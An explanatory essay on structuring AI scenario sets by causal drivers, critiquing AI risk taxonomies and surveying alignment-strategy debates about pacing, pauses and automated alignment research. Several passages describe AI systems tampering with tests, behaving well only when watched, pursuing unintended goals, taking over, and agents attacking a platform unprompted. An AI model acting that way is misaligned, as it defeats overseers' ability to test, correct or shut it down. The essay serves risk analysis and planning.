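# Structuring AI Scenario Sets Around Causal Drivers

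## What a scenario set is for and what it is made of

A scenario describes one possible future. Planners use scenarios to test plans rather than to forecast. Companies, armed forces and governments write them when a decision will bind them for years and nobody can say with confidence what the world will look like by the end. They usually write several to use together, called a scenario set. They check a plan, such as one for a new refinery or air force, against each scenario to find where the plan would fail. People who plan for advanced AI have adopted the method for much the same reason.

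Johansen's *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis* allows a set to include any future that might happen under certain assumptions about the world, even an improbable one. Much of the skill in building a set therefore lies in choosing a few futures from many. Wilkinson and Kupers recount in *Living in the Futures* (2013) that Pierre Wack, who led scenario work at Royal Dutch Shell in the 1970s, at first let his team consider anything that logic could not rule out. He gave this up because it produced too many scenarios to be useful.

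Planners also use the word in two senses. For Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, and his co-author Anthony Wiener, a scenario was a hypothetical sequence of events that showed how a situation might come about step by step, and what each actor could do along the way to prevent or encourage it. Other writers mean a picture of the world at a chosen date, regardless of how it came about. Bradfield (2012), in *Scenario success criteria*, reviews dozens of definitions and reports the names "chain" scenario for the first sense and "snapshot" scenario for the second. A snapshot can leave out causes, which a chain must include.

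### How scenarios differ from forecasts

A scenario writer supposes that something has happened and asks how well a plan would work in that case, whereas a forecaster states what will happen or how likely it is.

The classic case against relying on forecasts comes from Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*. He observed that forecasts are often right because tomorrow usually resembles today. This makes them dangerous, because people come to trust them and they fail at turning points, when a whole strategy may be going out of date. In the summer of 1981, the median prediction of five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. Wack did not think better forecasters would solve this problem. His examples come from a turbulent decade, and he concedes that forecasters did quite well for more than half of it, so his argument is about when errors occur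 rather than how many there are.

Wack wanted planners to identify developments whose causes have already occurred and separate them from the real uncertainties. For example, when heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, anyone can predict the flood that will reach the cities downstream over the following days. In a scenario set, these near-certain developments can stay the same across scenarios while the uncertain ones vary.

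AI is hard to forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, describes a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer within a year. Rewording a question can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years. Convergence Analysis, a group that applies scenario planning to AI risk, points to the more basic problem that forecasters like to start from a base rate, meaning how often similar events have turned out one way or the other, and nobody can calculate one for humanity coming through a transition like this.

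Sarma and colleagues conclude that planners should use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of optimising around a single date. Military staffs already work this way. They prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because such a war is plausible and would greatly harm anyone caught unprepared.

Scenarios and forecasts are less distinct than Wack made them. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett 2009) argues that a scenario is a forecast if "forecast" means any considered expectation about the future, and that planners can reasonably attach probabilities to it. Without probabilities, Millett says, executives drift towards the scenarios they find interesting, which tend to be the ones that flatter the company. The Shell planners and their successors have objected that probabilities imply more precision than anyone has, and that a team can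 usually agree on what is plausible but hardly ever on the odds. Millett's evidence is his own experience of more than 100 projects, most of which used a probabilistic method he helped to develop, and the other side also relies mostly on experience. Planners can leave the disagreement unresolved, because a scenario set is useful for testing plans whether or not someone later assigns probabilities to the scenarios.

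A set needs several scenarios because readers soon treat a single one as a forecast. Shell's teams began with six or seven, which were hard to keep in mind. By the mid-1970s they usually wrote three, and managers took the middle one as the best guess. From 1989 two became the norm. The size of a set depends on how its readers behave as well as on how uncertain the world is. Several scenarios also help in deciding what to forecast. If a strategy works in some futures and fails in others, as Convergence Analysis expects of most strategies for AI, the most useful forecast is about which of those two groups the actual future will belong to.

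### Drivers, levers and outcomes

A driver is a factor that helps determine how the future turns out and that the planner does not choose. One example is the automation of AI research. As AI systems do more of the work of designing, programming and testing the next AI systems, each generation may take less time to develop than the last. Sarma and colleagues call the extent of this speed-up the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. A foundation that funds safety research cannot set the pace of automation, so it has to make grants that will be useful whether the pace is fast or slow.

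A lever is a factor that the planner can set or strongly influence. Suppose the leading AI developers could agree to stop training more capable systems for a year. This joint pause is a lever for the heads of those companies, although none of them can bring it about alone. For a university group choosing its next project, the same pause is a driver, because the group can't influence whether it happens and must choose without knowing. Convergence Analysis notes that a fixed feature of the world for one actor may be a lever for another. Analysts therefore need to identify the planner before they sort factors into drivers and levers.

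An outcome results from drivers and from what people do. One example is loss of human control, in which AI systems act in ways people did not intend and people can no longer correct them or shut them down. No one chooses this outcome directly, so a scenario has to explain what led to it. Fast automation of research might leave developers a few weeks to examine each new system before its successor is ready, while a joint pause might give them a year. Whether they keep control depends on how fast research is automated, whether they pause, and how much examination the systems turn out to need.

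Different causes can lead to the same outcome. People might lose control of AI in a race with no pause, or after a pause during which one developer kept working in secret. An outcome can also cause later events. Convergence Analysis notes that an accident short of catastrophe could serve as a warning and improve the world's response to larger dangers. Someone asking whether this year's safety tests are good enough would treat that accident as an outcome, while someone asking whether governments will impose a pause next year would treat it as a driver.

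### Alignment and the choices it involves

Alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting a huge number of internal values until its answers and actions score well, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. This makes alignment a problem, because a system can score well for the wrong reasons. If developers reward it whenever its code passes a set of tests, it may learn to write good code or to tamper with the tests, and the score alone does not show which it has learned.

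How hard it will be to align very capable AI systems remains in dispute. Alignment difficulty is a driver for everyone, because researchers can look for better methods but cannot choose how hard the problem will be. The AI developer Anthropic has used a scenario set built on this one driver to think about its own strategy. As Convergence Analysis describes it, the set has an optimistic, an intermediate and a pessimistic scenario, and the company's research has a different use in each. In the optimistic scenario, better safety techniques help developers train beneficial systems. In the pessimistic scenario, the failure of those techniques is the warning sign, and good ways of measuring safety would convince other people to heed it.

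Alignment strategy means deciding what to do without knowing how hard alignment is. Funders and laboratories choose which research to back and how much of it to let AI systems do. Developers choose how much evidence of safety to require before they release a system or train a stronger one. Governments and developers decide when to slow down, for how long, and whether to do it without their rivals.

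### Where the methods came from

Scenario planning developed in the United States and France at about the same time. After the Second World War, the American military had to fund weapons that would take years to build, without knowing what the political situation would be by then, while its opponents designed weapons of their own. Kahn worked on this problem in the 1950s at RAND, which had begun as a joint project of the US Air Force and the Douglas Aircraft Company. He thought military planning relied on wishful thinking. His scenarios of nuclear war, including war by accident, showed the Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes, some much worse than others. In the 1960s he turned to social forecasting and public policy, and *The Year 2000*, his 1967 book with Wiener, brought the word "scenario" into the planning literature.

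Businesses then began using scenarios. Ian Wilson's team at General Electric produced four futures for the United States in 1971, and Wack, then at Shell's French company, tried Kahn's approach on the French energy market. The scenarios that Wack's group presented to Shell's top management in 1972 included a disruption of oil supplies around 1975. The disruption came in the autumn of 1973, and the episode made the method famous. Wilkinson and Kupers cite a US government report's estimate, from the early 2000s, that 85% of the scenario studies surveyed had used Shell's process or one derived from it.

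*The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning* (Bradfield, Wright and colleagues, 2005) sorts scenario methods into three schools. In Shell's school, intuitive logics, a team builds a few causal stories from near-certain developments and critical uncertainties. Critical uncertainties are the drivers the team judges both important and hard to predict.

The second school is called probabilistic modified trends. Two of Kahn's colleagues at RAND, Ted Gordon and Olaf Helmer, did much to found it. Its practitioners extend a past trend into the future, then ask experts which unprecedented events could change the trend, how likely each event is and how large its effect would be. In a more elaborate version, cross-impact analysis, the experts also estimate how one event would change the probability of another. Wilkinson and Kupers write that the American approach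 came to emphasise probability, while Millett says that Kahn saw no use for probabilities in his scenarios. Both can be right, because the probabilities came largely from Gordon and Helmer.

The third school is the French tradition of *la prospective*. The philosopher Gaston Berger founded it in the 1950s, after conventional forecasting had repeatedly failed in France, and French officials soon used it for the national economic plan of 1960 to 1965. Berger asked people to treat the future as "something to be created". In *An Invitation to Foresight*, de Jouvenel (2004) divides the work into exploring possible futures and finding policies that could bring about the desirable ones. Godet, who gave the school many of its computer-based tools, puts more weight on the second task in *Future memories* (2010) and complains that futurists have written too many scenarios and started too few projects.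 A planner in this tradition may begin with a desired outcome and work back to the actions that could produce it.

Morphological analysis originated separately in the work of the Swiss-American astronomer Fritz Zwicky. The analyst lists the possible values of several variables, forms every combination and removes the inconsistent ones. Zwicky presented the general idea at Oxford in his *Halley lecture* (1948), after he and others had applied it to the design of jet engines. He wanted to see all the possible solutions to a problem before choosing any. He held up Michael Faraday as a model, describing him as a scientist who looked for connections among things that exist side by side and paid less attention to "time sequences of cause and effect". Godet later added morphological analysis to the French school's toolkit, and defence planners also adopted it.

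Zwicky's remark about Faraday bears on a disagreement that still divides people who build scenario sets. Millett credits Wilson and Wack with turning the scenario from a sequence of events into an end state, regardless of the steps that led there. Wack's own account fits this poorly. He rejected sets that "merely quantify alternative outcomes of obvious uncertainties", such as oil at $20 or at $40 a barrel, because a manager can do nothing with them. He wanted managers to understand the forces that would push the price up or down. An AI set with one future of mild unemployment and another of mass unemployment has the same weakness, because it shows how severe the problem could be but not what would cause it or who could prevent it.

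Johansen takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that wars grow out of misperception, accident and runaway escalation, so a planner who insists on a convincing causal story will tend to leave out the wars that nobody can explain in advance. He therefore sorts external threats for Norway's defence planners into six classes, including strategic attack and terrorist attack, without specifying what triggers them. This suits a force that must respond to an attack whatever its cause, and it would also suit a team that drills the emergency shutdown of an AI system. It is much less useful to developers deciding whether to pause, because they need to know what a pause would change. Anyone assembling a scenario set for AI has to decide whether the scenarios should differ in their causes, their results, or both.

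## How to tell whether a scenario set mixes causes with outcomes

A list of AI risks can easily become a scenario set that mixes drivers, such as a race between developers, with outcomes, such as mass unemployment. This happens when someone groups the risks under a few headings and a planner later treats each heading as a separate future. Checking an existing set for this fault is worthwhile before building a new one.

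### Three tests

Suppose a set has three entries: "race between developers", "mass unemployment" and "loss of control".

**Could one entry cause another?** The analyst asks this about every pair of entries, in both directions. Here the race could cause both of the others, because companies in a hurry may automate jobs faster and skip safety checks. The analyst should write down each mechanism in a sentence, since almost anything can cause almost anything else through enough intermediate steps. If one entry could cause another, the two may be earlier and later stages of the same future. This isn't always a fault. Two drivers can influence each other, as when faster automation of AI research intensifies a race, and then the analyst keeps both and records which comes first. If the later entry is an outcome, the analyst should move it from the list of scenarios to the end of the stories.

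Two entries in a scenario set overlap if one future could belong to both. A reader can check for this by trying to describe such a future in a paragraph. This test catches some faults that the test for causation misses. For example, "AI progress is fast" and "one company is far ahead" need not cause each other, but both can be true at once, so they cannot serve as alternative futures.

When entries overlap, a planner also can't work out their combined probability from the list alone. Suppose the planner gives each of three entries a 10% chance. The chance that at least one comes true is 30% if no future belongs to more than one entry, about 27% (1 − 0.9³) if the entries are statistically independent, and 10% if all three describe the same future.

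**Do all the entries answer the same question?** The analyst writes down the question that each entry answers. "Race between developers" answers "How do developers treat one another?", "mass unemployment" answers "What happens to work?", and "loss of control" answers "Who is in charge at the end?" This test is the most useful for repairing a set because each question can become a variable with its own range of values, such as no race, a mild race and an intense race.

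A scenario set can pass all three tests and still be useless for a decision, because the tests only detect whether it mixes causes with outcomes. A set made up of mild, moderate and mass unemployment at a given date would pass, since all three are outcomes. The analyst still has to ask whether the scenarios differ in something the planner faces or in something the plan will help to bring about, because outcomes make poor columns in a decision table when the plan changes how likely they are.

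### Four categories of catastrophic risk

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the ways AI could cause a catastrophe into four categories. In malicious use, people deliberately use AI to do widespread harm, for instance by designing a pathogen. In an AI race, competition pushes companies and countries to deploy unsafe systems or to hand control over to them. Organisational risks are accidents at laboratories with a weak safety culture or poor security. Rogue AIs are systems that pursue goals against human interests and that people cannot control.

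There is a reasonable defence of the paper against the charge of mixing. The paper, written at the Center for AI Safety for a wide audience, presents its categories as "risk sources", not scenarios. It gives each a different kind of cause: intentional, structural, accidental, or internal to the AI system. On that account, all four are classified by cause. The difficulties begin when a planner uses them as four scenarios.

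The test for causation gives twelve questions, and the answer to at least five is "yes" in the paper's own examples. In one, a race leads a company to spend less on information security (race to organisational risk). One of its systems leaks, and someone with harmful aims gets hold of it (organisational risk to malicious use). In another, a race and a weak safety culture lead researchers to mistake general gains in capability for progress on safety. They then have less time to learn how to control their models, and release one that they lose control of (race and organisational risk to rogue AI). Malicious people might also release uncontrolled AI agents on purpose (malicious use to rogue AI). The paper has a separate section on these links.

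The test of overlap can be applied to the following story. Two companies are a few months apart in developing a system that can run research projects unaided. Managers at the company that is behind fear losing their investors, so they cut safety testing from six months to three weeks and overrule the engineers who object. During training, the system has learned to behave well whenever it appears to be under test, but it pursues a goal its developers never intended. Three weeks of testing do not reveal this. The company releases the system, and customers come to depend on it. By the time its behaviour changes, nobody can switch it off without stopping hospitals and payment networks.

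This scenario is an AI race, because competition caused the early release. It is also an organisational failure, because managers ignored their own engineers, and clearly a case of a rogue AI. It falls outside the fourth category, malicious use, only because nobody meant any harm. If a thief stole the system and set it loose, the scenario would fit that category too.

Hendrycks and colleagues tell a similar story but mention no rival. Their company runs many safety tests and retrains the system until it passes all of them. However, the system has only learned to appear safe, and the company loses control of it after release. Competition, carelessness and misalignment can therefore each be present or absent, which gives eight possible combinations. A planner who treats them as three separate scenarios never compares a careless laboratory under competitive pressure with an equally careless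 one that has no rival, so the planner cannot see whether reducing competition would have helped.

Writing out the questions shows how the mixture arises.

| Entry | Question it answers | Some of what the authors put under it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | What do the people using AI intend? | Bioterrorism, propaganda, release of uncontrolled agents |
| AI race | How much pressure are companies and armed forces under? | Automated warfare, mass unemployment, dependence on AI |
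| Organisational risks | How carefully do developers work? | Leaks, theft, neglect of safety research |
| Rogue AIs | What goals does the system have, and can people still correct it? | Gaming of goals, power-seeking, deception |

The right-hand column also mixes causes with outcomes. Mass unemployment is an outcome listed under one of its causes. Uncontrolled agents count as malicious use if someone released them deliberately and as rogue AIs if nobody did, although the people trying to stop them would face much the same problem. "Rogue AIs" covers both a system's flawed goals, which arise early in the scenario, and the loss of control at the end.

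The list works well for choosing where to intervene. Each category comes with remedies: restricted access and legal liability for malicious use, regulation and international coordination for races, audits and better security for organisations, and technical research for rogue AIs. Anyone who applies the list to the story of the two companies will find three places to stop it. But a funder dividing a budget between treaties, audits and technical research also needs to know how much each would achieve if the others succeeded or failed, and the list can't show that because its four categories overlap.

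### Separating causes from harms in the AI Risk Repository

Researchers have published dozens of lists like this one. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) tried to combine them into a single classification but could not. Some lists sorted risks by cause and others by hazard or harm. The team could not translate between a broad entry such as "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake" in one list and entries such as "Noisy Training Data" in another, so they built two classifications and applied both to the same database.

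The causal classification asks three things about each risk:

- **Entity:** did a human or an AI system cause it?
- **Intent:** was it an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal?
- **Timing:** did it occur before or after the system's deployment?

Each heading also allows the answer "other", for risks that are ambiguous or whose description doesn't specify an answer. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) traces the three headings to an earlier scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The second classification sorts risks into seven domains, such as misinformation, privacy and security, and AI system safety, which divide into 24 subdomains.

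According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), the first version of the database, in August 2024, held about 770 risks from 43 frameworks. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in the journal version of *The AI risk repository*, count 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. They could classify 1,480 of these by cause and 1,506 by domain. The frameworks attribute 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to humans, and 35% each to intentional and unintentional causes. They place 13% of the risks before deployment and 62% after it. These figures reflect what authors chose to write about, so they can't be used to estimate how often the harms occur.

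The split is useful mainly because it lets a user hold the harm fixed and vary the cause. For example, developers might train a system on toxic material before release, or a finished system might inadvertently show such material to its users. The harm is much the same, but different people would have to prevent it. The causal classification also passes the test for overlap by design, because each risk gets exactly one value under each heading. A common set of domains also makes gaps in coverage visible. The average framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains.

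Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the repository does not record how likely or severe a risk is, or how risks interact, which is a considerable loss for anyone who wants to build scenarios. Hendrycks and colleagues described how a race leads to lax security, but that link disappears once the race and the leak become separate rows in a database. The causal headings are also hard to apply when a story has several steps. In the story of the two companies, humans released the system but the AI did the damage. The developers did not intend the result, though the system arguably did. The misalignment arose before deployment and the harm came after it. A coder could defend more than one answer under every heading. The repository's team avoided this by coding each risk as its original author had presented it, and about a fifth of the risks ended up under "other" for entity. The team accepts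 that assigning a risk to either humans or AI simplifies cases that arise from both.

The domain classification also contains causes. Under socioeconomic and environmental harm, it lists "competitive dynamics" and "governance failure" alongside inequality and environmental damage. Part of the definition of competitive dynamics is that a race makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, so this entry can cause many of the others. The classification explicitly allows its domains to overlap.

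Another limit is that entity, intent and timing are facts about how a particular harm came about, so someone has to describe the harm before anyone can classify it. A planner therefore cannot build a scenario around "unintentional" or "after deployment". Drivers such as the strength of competition or the difficulty of alignment, by contrast, operate before any harm happens.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) makes a similar separation on a smaller scale, distinguishing each risk auditors test for from the mechanisms that produce it. Its worked example is the leaking of personal data. In disclosure, someone enters personal data while using the system, and the system later reveals it to another person. In memorisation, the system repeats personal data from its training material. Disclosure gets the worst severity score from a rate of 60%, but memorisation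 gets it from 30%, because a person whose data was in the training material doesn't know it was exposed. An auditor with a single entry called "privacy" would have to apply one threshold to both. The taxonomy also lists a third mechanism, in which one customer's data reaches another customer. The auditors have not yet written a test for it, which is easy to see because the mechanism has its own entry.

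### Repairing a set by finding its variables

Stories of AI takeover were fixed in this way in 2021. In these stories, AI systems with goals that people would not endorse end up making the most consequential decisions about the future. Paul Christiano, Andrew Critch, Daniel Kokotajlo and others had written seven of them, and readers found it hard to say how they differed. Three variables were enough to distinguish most of them.

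The first variable is whether AI capabilities jump suddenly or grow gradually. The second is whether one system takes over or many do. The last is the type of misalignment. In outer misalignment, developers train the system on an objective that rewards the wrong thing, and the system pursues it. In inner misalignment, the system learns a different goal during training, whatever the objective was.

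| Story | Speed | Systems that take over | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Sudden | One | Outer or inner |
| Flash economy | Sudden | Many | Outer |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | Gradual | Many | Outer |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Gradual | Many | Outer |
| Production web | Gradual | Many | Outer |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | Gradual | Many | Inner |
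| Soft takeoff to decisive advantage | Gradual | One | Outer or inner |

Two values for each of three variables make eight combinations, and the seven stories cover all but one. No story combines a sudden jump, many systems and inner misalignment. Three of the stories share a single combination but differ in how far the training objective is from what people want. In part 1 of "What failure looks like", systems pursue fairly sensible measures, such as fewer reported crimes, and some people may survive with little power. In "Production web", systems maximise output, and human extinction is the only likely result. Outer misalignment is therefore better treated as a scale than as a yes-or-no value.

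Of the three variables, speed is a driver for nearly every planner, but the other two are at least partly outcomes. Kokotajlo's story begins with many AI systems spread across the economy and ends with one defeating the rest, so the planner's driver is how many developers have comparable systems at the start. Speed also affects the number of systems, because a sudden advance leaves rivals less time to copy it. The type of misalignment results from alignment difficulty, which is a driver, and from the training methods developers choose, which are a lever.

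The larger problem is that all seven stories end in takeover. A planner can use them to compare routes to disaster, but a set in which every future goes wrong gives no sign of what would have made it go right. Follow-up work in the same year moved closer to the causes by comparing the stories on four more characteristics:

- the crucial decisions that governments and companies get wrong
- the strength of the competitive pressure to keep deploying dangerous systems
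- the capabilities a system needs in order to take over
- how far developers can correct misbehaviour with short-term fixes

The decisions are levers for those who make them. Competitive pressure and the effectiveness of short-term fixes are much closer to drivers. If fixes keep working however capable the systems become, developers can keep the systems safe by patching them. If fixes never work, a run of small accidents may persuade people to slow down. The most dangerous case lies in between, where fixes work on weaker systems, give everyone confidence and then fail on a highly capable one. This is an argument rather than a finding, and it assumes that people heed early accidents, which they don't in several of the stories. But it describes how an outcome depends on a driver, which a list sorted by type of disaster can't show.

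*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) applies a similar fix to a wider range of dangers. It describes each of six familiar risks along seven dimensions. The risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict.

- **Intent:** whether anyone meant to cause the harm.
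- **Competency:** whether the AI succeeds at something people do not want or fails at something they do.
- **Entity:** whether humans, AI systems or both are responsible.
- **Polarity:** whether one agent causes the harm or several do by interacting.
- **Linearity:** whether events follow a simple chain or involve feedback.
- **Reach:** whether the harm stays with those involved or spills over to others.
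- **Order:** whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of some earlier effect.

Causes and outcomes both appear here, since intent concerns how the harm begins and reach concerns where it ends up. This isn't a problem because they are in separate columns, whereas the list by Hendrycks and colleagues puts them in the same column.

The dimensions are better for suggesting remedies than for telling futures apart. Chin attaches measures to many of the values, such as customer identity checks for intentional harm and maps of agent interactions when several agents are involved. But weapons and cyberattacks get the same value on six of the seven dimensions. Some values are also questionable. For example, Chin classes the reach of weapons as confined to those directly involved, but an engineered pandemic would harm other people too. He concedes that the choice of dimensions is subjective.

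His second step is more useful to a scenario writer. For each risk, he traces a path from a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm, through an event to a consequence. For sudden loss of control, the hazard is a superintelligent AI, the event is the AI making biological weapons and building drones, and the consequence is human extinction. This scenario also involves biological weapons, so the six risks still overlap, but the path shows where. The method works least well for geopolitical conflict, where the hazard is an already unstable world, almost any event could set off a war, and the path starts with an AI race. Chin gives no probabilities, and each path is one of many that could lead to the same harm.

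### When overlapping lists do harm

Some authors let their categories overlap on purpose. Discussions of AI risk often divide it into accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, where someone uses it to cause harm. In 2019 Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that this division leaves out a lot, since technology can do damage even when it works as designed and nobody intends harm. They proposed also looking at structure, meaning the incentives that lead even competent and well-meaning people to take harmful actions. Others then began to treat "structural risk" as a third category alongside accidents and misuse.

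Sam Clarke, who wrote *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* with Jess Whittlestone, thinks this is a misunderstanding. Structure is primarily a perspective that an analyst can take on any risk. Clarke compares it to preventing avalanches by looking at the steepness of hiking trails instead of trying to stop every hiker who might set one off. One example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they worried that it would make the car overcautious and look worse than competitors' vehicles. The crash was partly an accident, because some incompetence was involved, but there was also an incentive to trade safety for performance. Putting it in a single category would leave out part of the explanation.

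A commenter objected that even "accident" was too generous, since the engineers must have known that the car would be less safe. Clarke largely agreed, and added that bad intentions, incompetence and incentives usually mix, so sorting risks by which one is "mostly" to blame does little but confuse people. The discussion also produced a list that would pass all three tests. Lawyers distinguish harm that a person intended, harm the person knew would follow as a side effect, harm the person knew might follow, harm the person should have foreseen, and harm nobody could have expected. All five categories concern what the person knew and wanted, and a single act by one person fits only one of them.

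The defence of perspectives is sound for Clarke's purpose of noticing causes that one would otherwise miss. But Clarke notes that the boundaries matter once someone asks what share of AI risk is structural, or how much money should go to reducing structural risk. If structure is a way of looking at every risk, the first question has no answer. Clarke suggests asking instead how important incentives are as a cause of a given risk, or how much changing them would reduce it compared with other measures.

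Overlap is equally harmless in an index. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) classifies passages about AI in company annual reports and instructs its classifier to apply every category that a passage supports. A reader looking for cyberattacks wants every relevant passage, including those that also concern misinformation. The domains of the AI Risk Repository also work as an index. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that, as of April 2026, researchers had mapped more than 1,000 governance documents to the repository's risks and to several other classifications.

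Lists of outcomes can also show what is at stake. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) opposes a race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, partly on the ground that there are several independent catastrophic risks. Even if developers align such a system perfectly, whoever controls it might use it to dominate the world, and a rival country might go to war to prevent that. The list supports the argument by showing that solving alignment would leave other dangers in place. The argument requires only that removing one risk does not remove the rest. Adding up the probabilities of the listed risks would be a mistake, since one future could contain both the war and the domination.

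Sorting by outcome also suits emergency responders, for the same reason that Johansen's classes of threat suit a defence force, but such a set should list only outcomes. If an exercise planner lists "AI race" next to "system copying itself to outside servers", the team can practise only for the second.

Mixing causes with outcomes creates problems when people count, label or compare scenarios. *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a safety benchmark built around Korean cultural risks, describes a labelling problem in an earlier benchmark. That benchmark had separate categories for economic harm and fraud, although both cover financial damage, and for physical harm and illegal activity, although both cover violent acts. To draw clearer boundaries, *KSAFE-MM* sorts risks by how the harm arises.

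Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett asked leading researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each kind of scenario was to be responsible. On average, respondents gave about half the probability to three well-known takeover scenarios, about a quarter to war and misuse, and the remaining quarter to "other". But some of those who chose "other" described variants of the three takeover scenarios, so the share for those scenarios should be more than half and could be as high as about three quarters. Someone using the survey to divide research money would face a margin of error of up to 25 percentage points caused by the categories rather than by uncertainty about AI.

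## Starting from the decisions in alignment strategy

A planner who looks for the variables behind a muddled scenario set may find far more than anyone can use. The planner can narrow them down by starting from a decision and keeping only the variables whose values affect which plan is best.

People working on AI argued over at least four such decisions in the second half of 2026.

| Decision | Who faces it | Driver it turns on |
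|---|---|---|
| Improve current training methods or look for new ones | Funders, laboratories | Whether current methods will still work on much more capable systems |
| How far to rely on AI for alignment research | Laboratories | How much of that research people can check |
| When to slow development | Developers, governments | How fast AI is speeding up AI research |
| Whether to invest in a joint pause | Funders, campaigners, governments | Whether rivals would join a pause and keep to it |

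### The evidence on each driver

A laboratory that improves its current training methods is betting that they will keep working as systems become more capable. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment that gives this bet some support. Research agents built from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 each tried to reduce one kind of misbehaviour, such as deception or flattery, in another model. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, checked the result on public benchmarks and tried again. The best methods significantly reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour with little loss of general ability, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

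This is only modest evidence that current methods will suffice. The agents reduced failures that researchers already know how to measure, and a model a few times larger is a small step towards the systems that worry funders. In the story of the two companies, the system behaved well whenever it appeared to be under test, so it could have done well on a benchmark too.

The same experiment bears on how much alignment research to hand over to AI. Chen and colleagues gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to devise methods for the same benchmarks, and the best AI methods beat theirs. Starting the agents off with human ideas did not help. But the agents had a score to aim at. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), says that common alignment failures can be counted but that the success of alignment research is extremely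 hard to measure.

*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) argues that laboratories could delegate "number-go-up tasks", problems whose results anyone can verify, even to AI systems they do not trust. People would still have to decide which numbers are worth raising. Some questions are also hard to turn into a number, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

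AI does worse where the only standard is expert judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better proposal for safety research in each of 92 pairs. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers. The benchmark includes only pairs on which the researchers felt confident and largely agreed, so it leaves out many of the judgements a laboratory would find hardest.

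Models already beat experts at choosing experiments when the results can be scored. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight open-ended problems from AI research and development. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt (error range 1.15 to 4.37). If most of the remaining alignment work resembles these problems, a laboratory can delegate nearly all of it to AI. If much of it resembles judging proposals, the laboratory needs to keep people on it, and AI may speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety.

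That possibility is one reason to slow development, and the disagreement is about when. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that a slowdown made little sense in 2023. Researchers could learn little from the weak models of the time about the dangers of capable ones, so nobody could have used the extra time well. Two developments persuaded him that the time had come. AI had been speeding up the creation of its own successors since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. He thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment.

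His November essay is more specific. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law with five elements:

- compulsory risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- outside evaluators working inside the companies
- a speed limit to prevent AI from building ever better AI without human involvement
- measures to pace the frontier of AI as a whole

The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which no company could use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It wanted time to secure its models against theft and improve their alignment.

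In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds this hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if six more generations of models remain before the point of no return, 14 days for each comes to 84 days. He wants Anthropic to stop, whatever its competitors do.

Another proposal, "plan C", is to slow down later. The more careful companies would build very powerful AI as fast as they could, then use their lead over rivals to make it safe before releasing it. The writer Scott Alexander wants to keep this option available. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this is in practice the same as openly trying to dominate.

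The one advantage of slowing late is that developers can learn more from more capable models, which follows from Amodei's own argument about 2023. But slowing late works only if the developer recognises the last safe moment and still has a lead when it arrives. That is conceivable if AI speeds up research gradually. If the speed-up is steep, the moment may pass between rounds of safety tests. Sherburn's results for this driver depend on the measure used. The best models' advantage in efficiency with computing power has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Performance measured by the quality of the models' final results doubles about every 14.6 months, and that trend has not changed.

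The value of a joint pause depends on what other people do. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) debate how people who want to reduce AI risk should divide their money and effort. Someone who chooses to slow AI down could, for instance, pay for ways to verify that no one is training a model in secret. That money would be largely wasted if rivals would never agree to a pause, or would agree and then cheat.

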